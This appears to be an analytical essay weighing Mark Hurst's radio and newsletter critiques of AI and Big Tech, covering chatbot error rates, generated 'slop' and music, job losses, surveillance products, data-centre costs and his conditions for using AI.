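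These rates cover only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest would give about six wrong answers. One that answers only 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest would give two, but it would leave 48 questions unanswered. The firm didn't test AI Overviews, which draw on web pages, so its figures don't measure how often Google's summaries are wrong today.

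The comparison does count against treating all LLMs alike. In September 2024 Creative Good approvingly quoted a developer of the Vivaldi browser who called LLMs "confident-sounding lying machines". That is a fair complaint about a model that usually guesses when it lacks the answer, but much less fair about one that nearly always declines to answer instead. Google, the target of the 2024 show, now makes the two models in this comparison that guess least. The difference between models helps Hurst's case against companies, though. If some models can guess so rarely, frequent guessing isn't just an unavoidable flaw of the technology, and a company that sells a model that guesses half the time has to explain why.

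In the episode, Hurst also quotes the novelist Cory Doctorow, who asks why Google would build an LLM to sort through the garbage in its results when it could stop serving the garbage. Doctorow's answer is that Google spends tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine, which costs less than being the best one. Better summaries wouldn't fix this problem, and they might make it worse for people who write web pages, because readers satisfied with a summary don't need to click. One listener, who runs a business alone, commented that visits to her website had "nosedived over the last year". AI Overviews were six days old then, so something else must have caused most of that fall.

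Hurst also worries about what those pages contain. "Slop" usually means low-quality generated material published in bulk, and it was the theme of Hurst's *Generative AI and the "cesspool internet"* (2024), a July interview with the journalist Jason Koebler. In September he passed on a list of examples from an article by Max Read in New York magazine, including the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which had stopped taking submissions because it was receiving so many generated stories. The Los Angeles Times's *Bing and other AI programs are meant to behave like humans* (2023) had covered this nineteen months earlier, along with similar complaints from two other magazines. It is still his best example, because the harm is easy to follow. A chatbot can write a story in seconds, but an editor needs several minutes to reject it, so even worthless stories can shut out human writers.

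WordFreq, a project that tracked how often people use words online, stopped updating its database because its creator no longer trusted any data on human language after 2021. Even well-written generated text spoils a record of how humans write if nobody can tell it apart from human writing.

The rest of the list is weaker. Hurst writes that scientific research is "getting slopped", with up to 10% of papers using generative AI, but some researchers may only have used a chatbot to fix their grammar, for example when writing in a second language. Read reported that some generated books were already on library shelves, but neither Read nor Hurst says how many. The half-filled library in the passage Hurst quotes is Read's picture of "the worst version of the slop future".

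### Music, jobs and the Luddites

Hurst was playing AI-generated entertainment on air within months of ChatGPT's release. *Our AI-generated future* (February 6, 2023) was about "AI-extruded text and music". He played parts of *Nothing, Forever*, an endless imitation of Seinfeld streamed on Twitch. It had taken more human work than it seemed to, since three to seven people had spent four years on it part-time. He also covered Google's MusicLM, which turned written descriptions into music, and Soundraw, which promised royalty-free tunes made to order.

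One listener thought Hurst was overlooking the likelihood that trash would fail because nobody would tune in, while another wrote that "it will get really good" and that people would listen to anything. The streaming service Deezer has since reported, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that these tracks account for only 1–3% of plays. In 2025 up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent, which usually means that someone set up software to play tracks repeatedly and collect the royalties.

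The flood Hurst warned about is real, but few people on Deezer are listening to it. Deezer labels such tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so the low listening doesn't prove that people reject the music. A service that promoted the tracks might see far more plays. The fraud harms musicians more clearly. Streaming services commonly divide a pool of money according to plays, so undetected fake plays take income from everyone else, even when no person listens to the tracks.

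Deezer's figures also leave out music that nobody chooses to play, such as the background to an advertisement. Hurst's *Michael Shelley on AI-generated music* (2024) discussed this kind of music. Shelley, another WFMU presenter, had used a program called Udio to make jingles for his show, and the listeners mostly liked them. One asked whether it mattered if a pop song came from AI or from "the one guy in Sweden who writes every pop song". A presenter at a listener-funded station might never have hired singers, so the jingles may not have taken work from anyone, but an advertising agency that did the same would be replacing people it used to pay.

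The show's page links to the historian Lewis Mumford's 1964 essay, *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, to explain what is wrong with enjoying the jingles. Mumford described modern technology as offering "a magnificent bribe", in which people get abundance and comfort provided they accept whatever the system supplies and ask for nothing else. This is a better objection than saying that the music is bad, because it applies even if the jingles are good. It concerns what people give up by relying on a few companies for them. But it gives no way to tell when a convenience becomes a bribe. Drum machines and recorded music also put some musicians out of work, and WFMU depends on records.

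In January 2025 Hurst invited Ken Freedman, WFMU's station manager, to listen to more AI-generated audio on the show. The songs in Hurst's *Ken Freedman and Mark Hurst listen to AI* (2025) included "I Love Pushin People Over in the Supermarket" and a kung-fu funk number attributed to a made-up band and dated 1967. The two men also listened to a podcast about WFMU generated by Google's NotebookLM, with two synthetic hosts whom the audience loathed. Another item was a much-ridiculed generated textbook for a literature class at UCLA. This was good radio, but Hurst picks examples for such a show because they are odd or awful, so they are weak evidence about generated audio in general. The show was not only mockery, since it included a track by Henry Lowengard, a regular listener who works the stranger output of an old language model into finished pieces.

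Several commenters complained that one of WFMU's own online streams used AI presenters, and a few said they avoided it for that reason. Loyal fans of a station known for its human DJs are not typical listeners, but they show that some people will stop using a service they otherwise like because it uses AI.

Hurst's argument about workers relies on his comparison with the Luddites, which is useful because it holds even if AI isn't brilliant. A machine that makes worse stockings can still ruin a stocking maker if they are cheap enough, and a mediocre AI-generated jingle can do the same to a composer. But Hurst leaves out the people with little money for clothes, who benefited from cheaper cloth. The comparison also fits poorly with his claim that AI's promises are "nothing but a con", since the frames the Luddites smashed did work.

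Jon Bateman, who hosts a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, considers the possibility that companies are mostly using AI as an excuse for job cuts they wanted to make anyway, a practice known as "AI washing". If the technology then flopped, he suggests, the trend would probably end fairly quickly. AI can threaten jobs in the long run only if it does at least part of the work. Hurst can worry about both possibilities, but workers need to know which is happening, because a company that fired people after believing a false promise about AI may have to hire some of them back.

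On July 9, 2026, Hurst published the column *AI and being "left behind"*. He summed it up in the Creative Good archive: "A century-old company adopts AI. We don't have to." The fear of being left behind is a powerful sales argument because it works even on people who see no use for the product. Hurst is right that a company's decision to buy something doesn't prove that anyone else needs it.

Many employees don't have that choice, though. Fortune's *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance* (2026) features Eric Vaughan, the head of the software company IgniteTech, who thinks the main obstacle to AI is staff who won't use it. The same article cites a Deloitte study in which executives spent 93% of their AI budgets on technology and 7% on helping employees adopt it, so some of what managers call resistance may be a lack of training. Vaughan's firm is an extreme case and doesn't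 show how often people lose their jobs this way. But Hurst can turn down AI because he owns his company, and an employee who did the same at a firm like IgniteTech could be fired.

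## Company power, surveillance and the alternatives Hurst recommends

Hurst thinks the whole industry is wrong to let a few people decide how everyone else will use technology. A manager who can fire people for avoiding AI is a small example. He doesn't blame the technology itself. In June 2026 he wrote that he knows "tech can be better", but that Silicon Valley now builds everything for "extraction", a term he takes from the legal scholar Tim Wu. Extraction makes the very rich richer and concentrates their power. In November he told Plutopia News Network that he hoped people would get AI through "a different system", with different leaders.

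Hurst's diagnosis mixes a motive, growth above all else, with market power. Plenty of small companies share the motive, but powerful companies can act on it without losing customers, who have nowhere else to go. Better bosses would fix the problem if the motive is the main cause, but if power is, they would bring only temporary relief, and governments need to regulate the companies or break them up. Hurst wants both better bosses and government action. In 2024 he praised Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, for taking on monopolies, and in 2026 he praised family firms for their values.

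### Surveillance by default

In September 2024 Hurst wrote for Creative Good about LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network. 404 Media had reported that LinkedIn was training AI on members' data before updating its terms of service. Members could opt out in their settings, but LinkedIn had opted them in by default and, according to Hurst, told nobody. He says this applied to all users, though LinkedIn at first left out members in the European Union, where privacy law is stricter. The exception supports his argument, because the same company with the same technology behaved better where regulators could punish it.

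Members who have never heard of the switch can't use it. Those who object strongly can close their accounts, but recruiters and former colleagues will still be on LinkedIn, so leaving hurts them a lot and barely affects the company. Even Hurst hasn't avoided LinkedIn entirely. In Creative Good's *Reflections on GEL 2026* (2026), his account of a conference about life without Big Tech, he thanks an attendee for letting him draw on her LinkedIn post.

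It is harder to say whom the training harmed. Hurst calls the switch a "surveillance setting", but training a model on millions of posts doesn't involve watching any particular member. His complaint about consent is stronger, because LinkedIn used members' posts without asking.

The same column quotes Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison as saying that with AI surveillance "citizens will be on their best behavior". Hurst takes this as an open plan for "an authoritarian surveillance state". He leaves out that Ellison was also talking about recording the police, and Ellison's enthusiasm doesn't show what Microsoft wants from LinkedIn posts. But Ellison is right that AI changes surveillance. Software can analyze all the footage from city cameras, most of which went unwatched for decades because watching it takes people.

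The surveillance scholar Chris Gilliard came on Techtonic in May 2024. Hurst's reading list for the episode, WFMU's *Chris Gilliard on what AI is really for* (2024), opens with Sam Altman's wish for an AI like a "super-competent colleague" who knows everything about your life. The next item is an interview in which Altman mused that an AI might testify against its user. Such an assistant can remind you of what you promised your sister in March only if a company has a record of it, and a court or a thief can go after that record.

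That November, WFMU's *Dystopia update* (2024) covered a product from Coresight AI that alerts a shop's security staff when customers and employees interact in unusual ways, for example when a returning customer always goes to the same employee. Hurst quoted Gilliard's view that such surveillance is meant to reduce social life to a "norm" that corporations dictate. A retailer would probably answer that it wants to catch cashiers who give their friends free goods. Both motives can be true, and either way a cashier who likes to chat with a regular has to worry about the software. A more optimistic listener wrote that nobody would ever stop people from chatting with cashiers.

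In September 2025, Hurst criticized the Friend, a small plastic disc worn around the neck that picks up what the user says and their conversations with other people. A chatbot replies by text message. On Creative Good, Hurst published his photograph of a subway advertisement for the device with the line "I'll ride the subway with you", and asked whether this was a promise or a threat. He had made a similar objection to Google Glass twelve years earlier. The wearer has agreed to the recording, but the person in the next seat hasn't. Two reviewers for Wired found that the Friend made people around them uneasy, and one called it "incredibly antisocial".

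More broadly, Hurst fears that products like this will "normalize practices and habits" for generations. The Friend doesn't fit his diagnosis well, though, because a startup makes it. A company doesn't need a monopoly to sell an intrusive gadget, and people remain free not to buy one. The reviews he quotes also count against normalization, since if everyone finds one device creepy, people may learn to object to the next. Facebook's camera glasses, which he mentions in the same passage, fit his argument better because Facebook has the money to keep selling them until people stop minding.

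Hurst is sometimes too quick to believe that surveillance works. WFMU's *What tech is hiding* (2023) has the heading "Your devices are listening to you" above images from a web page that the marketing firm CMG Local had taken down. Marketing firms have an incentive to exaggerate how well they can target customers. Hurst doubts AI companies' claims about curing cancer, and claims about eavesdropping deserve the same doubt until someone produces the recordings.

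### Who pays for data centres

On air in August 2026, Hurst played recordings of three data centres, buildings full of computers that run services such as chatbots. In Creative Good's *The sound of data centers* (2026), he compares the one in New Jersey to an amplified lawnmower and the one in northern Virginia to a jet engine. The third, in Michigan, was built directly opposite an elderly couple's longtime home. All three companies told local reporters that they obeyed the noise rules and were "taking it seriously".

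Hurst found these recordings in television reports about complaints, so they may not be typical. But Business Report's *The booming business of quieting data centers* describes a lawsuit by residents of Southaven, Mississippi, against Elon Musk's xAI over squealing and engine noise. Acoustics consultants used to arrive after the complaints but now work with developers before construction, which suggests that complaining has had some effect.

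In November 2025 Hurst interviewed Pat Garofalo, who writes a newsletter about corporate subsidies, for the episode "Citizens are being forced to pay for Big Tech data centers". Citizens can pay as taxpayers, because many states exempt data centres from sales tax. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites estimates by the group Good Jobs First that Texas lost over $1 billion this way in 2025 and Virginia over $700 million in 2024. Those totals are too high if some companies would have built elsewhere without the exemption. A few states have made a fairer comparison, between what they gave up and what they got back, and found that they lost between 52 and 70 cents of every dollar.

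Residents can also pay through their electricity bills. *In the Shadow of Big Tech* (Barrow, 2025) blames data centres for rising costs in Virginia, Ohio, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. A utility that builds power lines for a data centre may spread the expense over all its customers, and heavy new demand can raise the price of power. Regulators could make data centres pay for their own lines, so how much residents pay depends partly on politics.

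In his column *Don't let the data center come to town*, Hurst writes about Bessemer, a majority-Black city in Alabama where the mayor and others signed agreements not to discuss a planned data centre, which makes the deal hard to argue about. The data centre would be as big as 18 Walmart Supercenters and use as much electricity in a year as a city the size of Seattle. In *The Cult of Data Centers*, from Garofalo's newsletter Boondoggle, a protester in Oklahoma carries a sign reading "NDAs BETRAY". This secrecy is some of Hurst's best evidence that power is the problem, because a town could get the same bad deal on a car factory if the factory's owner were rich enough to demand silence.

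His evidence on water is vaguer. He wrote in June 2026 that, according to a UN report, AI would on current trends consume as much water by 2030 as a billion people. He doesn't say whether that means only the water they drink or all the water they use at home. A billion people drinking two litres a day each would consume about 0.7 trillion litres a year. If they each used 100 litres a day for drinking, washing, cooking and flushing, the total would be 36.5 trillion, or fifty times as much. A world total also can't show whether a particular town will run short, since that depends on the local supply and on how the data centre cools its machines. The column gives no worldwide figure for electricity, only a reference to "the electricity drain".

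Andy Masley, who taught high-school physics for seven years, is one of the better-known critics of such comparisons. *Andy Masley on the data center backlash* (2026), a podcast episode, presents him as accepting that data centres cause noise and air pollution, and that building them occasionally disrupts nearby water supplies, while opposing a wider "environmental panic". Hurst's case holds up fairly well against that criticism if he limits it to harms to people living near data centres. Not all of those people agree with him. In California Sun's *Emily Hoeven on the inversion of AI's discontent* (2026), Hoeven, a San Francisco Chronicle columnist, reports more dread in the Bay Area than in host towns such as Ellendale, North Dakota. Her column's headline quotes someone saying "We were a dying little town", and people in such a place may reasonably accept some noise.

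Hurst's June guest, the professor Dave Karpf, argues that the backlash might set off the collapse of the AI bubble, and Hurst finds this persuasive. If enough towns refuse new data centres, the companies can't deliver the growth that investors have paid for. *The Data Center Veto*, from the technology business publication Stratechery, argues that ordinary people have a sort of veto over AI because data centres, unlike software releases, need a town's permission.

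The veto has limits. Officials in Saline township, Michigan, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Ellison's Oracle. The developers sued the township, which has 3,000 people, and forced a settlement that let them build, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*. Refusals could also make existing data centres more valuable, which would help the companies that already have the most. Hurst recommends attending public meetings, which he says has defeated some proposals. His example is Wisconsin Rapids, Wisconsin, where residents booed and heckled Eric Adams, the former mayor of New York, when he came to promote a data centre. "This is how we defeat Big Tech", Hurst writes, but he doesn't say whether the town turned the project down.

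### Three conditions for using AI

In *When is it OK to use AI?*, published on May 19, 2026, Hurst says he will use AI occasionally on three conditions. It must not harm him, and he worries that habitual use damages people's thinking. It must not use water and power unnecessarily, and it must not feed data or money to "the oligarchs". He occasionally puts a question to Duck.ai or Lumo, which he calls privacy wrappers. He adds that he can answer only for himself.

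Duck.ai, a service from the search company DuckDuckGo, passes a question to an AI model without revealing who asked it. It launched in 2024 with a choice of models, some from OpenAI and Anthropic and others that anyone can download. Businesses normally pay OpenAI for each question they send to its models, so a free Duck.ai question sent to one of them can still earn OpenAI a fraction of a cent. OpenAI also receives the text, including any names the user typed. On a strict reading, this fails Hurst's third condition. Lumo comes closer to meeting it. The Swiss company Proton launched Lumo in 2025 with downloadable models on servers that Proton controls, and customers pay Proton for extra features.

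Neither service reduces the use of water and power, since the computers need cooling whoever owns them. But an occasional question needs very little water, according to figures Hurst has passed on. WFMU's *Can we make better choices in tech?* (2024) quotes an estimate of 500 millilitres for a conversation of 20 questions, or 25 millilitres each. Someone who asked ten questions a week would use 13 litres a year, about as much as two minutes in the shower. A listener objected that companies use the energy to build the model and that they recycle the cooling water. This is only partly right, because answering questions also takes energy and many cooling systems lose water to evaporation.

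The word "unnecessarily" makes this condition hard to apply, because a lax user could call anything necessary. A strict user would ask almost nothing, since a library or an ordinary search could answer most of the questions people put to a chatbot.

A paid daily habit fails Hurst's test much more clearly. A subscriber paying $20 a month gives an AI company $240 a year and a detailed record of what is on their mind. Hurst also warns about habitual use, which he says research links to "cognitive decline" and "digital dementia", among other things. He names no study in the column, so a reader can't tell how much use is too much. A programmer whose job depends on the tool could plausibly call the electricity it uses necessary, but would still be sending money to the oligarchs.

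Running a model on one's own computer does best on the third condition. The questions stay on the machine and nobody charges for the answers. Even if Meta or Google made the model, they earn nothing from the download. Running it at home may do worse on the second condition, because a home computer may use more electricity per answer than a data centre, which can answer many people at once on the same chips. It doesn't help with the first, because someone who lets a model do all their thinking is no better off for owning it than renting it.

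### Refusing alone and refusing together

One person who cancels a subscription makes no visible difference to a company with hundreds of millions of users. On Hurst's 2024 dystopia page, the closest thing to a reply comes from the novelist Octavia Butler. When a student asked her for the answer to the disasters in her books, she said there were thousands of answers and "You can be one of them if you choose to be." This is encouraging, but it doesn't explain how thousands of individual efforts would combine to have an effect.

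Janet Vertesi's work suggests one way to reduce Big Tech's power. Vertesi, a sociologist at Princeton, has boycotted Google since 2012 and runs the Opt-Out Project, which helps people replace Big Tech's services with ethical alternatives. Hurst posted her conference talk in Creative Good's *New GEL video* (2026), and his own guide, Good Reports, also recommends alternatives. A few thousand departures would barely affect Google, but they can keep a small email company in business. That preserves an alternative for people who want to leave later, perhaps after a scandal, which reduces Google's power a little.

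Some companies leave customers no alternative. In WFMU's *Jesse Jarnow on ticketing apps and live music* (2026), Hurst's guest, a music journalist, complains that ticketing apps have "infected almost every venue" in New York. In 2024, a *Techtonic* listener described buying a ticket for a concert in Los Angeles and then learning that the arena required an app, which asked for a photo and a licence plate number and couldn't run on an old iPhone. Another listener advised boycotting the ticket seller, the arena and the musician, which would be consistent but would mean missing the concert.

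Refusing AI can have much more serious consequences at work. In June, Hurst wrote about Chad Whitacre, a software developer who had announced in a typewritten letter that he was leaving technology to become "AI Amish". Whitacre still needed a wage, so he took a job at Home Depot. Hurst admires him but isn't following him. Hurst has gone back to writing some letters by hand and half-jokingly proposes a social network that runs on the postal service, but he is staying online and on the radio to "raise the alarm". He doesn't say, in this column or the one on the three conditions, what an employee should do when a manager demands AI.

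Hurst's 2024 show on better choices included Buxton, a Massachusetts boarding school that replaced its students' smartphones with simple Light Phones. A teenager who gives up a smartphone alone loses touch with friends, but loses less when those friends give theirs up too. One student "practically had a breakdown" at the news and later said it hadn't been as bad as he expected, though he still objected that the school had decided without the students. His complaint is close to Hurst's about Big Tech, since the powerful can also impose a collective choice.

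Others are arguing about how far to go. In *When, How, and Why to Abandon the Internet*, Hendrix and Rand (2026) collected voice memos from Vertesi, the writer Douglas Rushkoff and others after a conference at Georgetown on life without digital data. Hendrix and Rand distinguish logging off, which anyone can do, from rebuilding the internet on public or community networks, which takes money and organisation. Hurst logs off to some extent and also promotes rebuilding.

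He put most of his effort in 2026 into Gel. The morning talks covered the city's first Repair Café, the importance of seeds, the origins of a popcorn company and Vertesi's break with Google. In the afternoon, attendees toured a seed farm or a neon studio, or took a mindfulness walk. Creative Good's *The best thing ever written about GEL* (2026) quotes Chronogram's question, "Can a roller rink defeat Silicon Valley?", and Hurst answers, "I certainly hope so." A roller rink can't do that directly, and most of the programme had little to do with AI, but Hurst argues that people need somewhere to meet before they can build anything else. The attendees he quotes were delighted, and one called Gel "collective repair", but he chose the quotations, and it is too early to know whether anyone went home and started something.

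Even a well-run company with kind motives can have its systems fail, and the damage is greater if everyone uses them. This is a better reason to keep alternatives alive, because it doesn't depend on AI being harmful. The following month, in WFMU's *Radio is the future, feat. Lori Emerson* (2026), Hurst linked to reports of failures at Microsoft, at Apple and in a classified American government network. Wired wrote that hospitals and schools had learned what it means to depend on "a single company's systems". Independent radio can keep people informed during an outage, as Emerson's enthusiasm for it suggests, though a hospital would also need a second supplier for its computers.

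Hurst was more hopeful about politics than he had been for years. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November 2026 (Tonkin, 2026, *Governments come and go. The work goes on*). In *A path opens*, published by Creative Good on November 6, 2026, Hurst calls the election a referendum on Silicon Valley's leaders, who had stood beside Donald Trump at his inauguration and used their alliance with him to push AI into schools and workplaces. He writes that one trillionaire spent half a billion dollars on the campaign and lost.

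Voters in some places certainly cared about the issue. In *The data-center backlash has broken into the midterms*, Drapeau (2026) argued in August that the industry needed a new bargain with the country, not just better publicity. But people also vote on prices, wars and much else, and Hurst offers no polling showing that Big Tech decided the result. If he is right that it did, the oligarchs have less power than he often suggests, since they lost an election after spending that much. He also names no law he wants the new Congress to pass.

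He turns instead to two companies he admires. Mohonk Mountain House is a Catskills resort still owned by its founding Quaker family, and its president told the Gel audience about values such as simplicity and stewardship. Gund Co., a manufacturer in St. Louis, has not laid anyone off in 75 years, according to the Wall Street Journal. Hurst credits their values, and family ownership may help, since no outside shareholders are demanding faster growth. But Mark Zuckerberg also controls the company he founded, Meta, because he can outvote its outside shareholders. Mohonk also differs from Meta in a way Hurst doesn't mention, which is that a guest who dislikes the resort can book another hotel without needing their friends to switch too.
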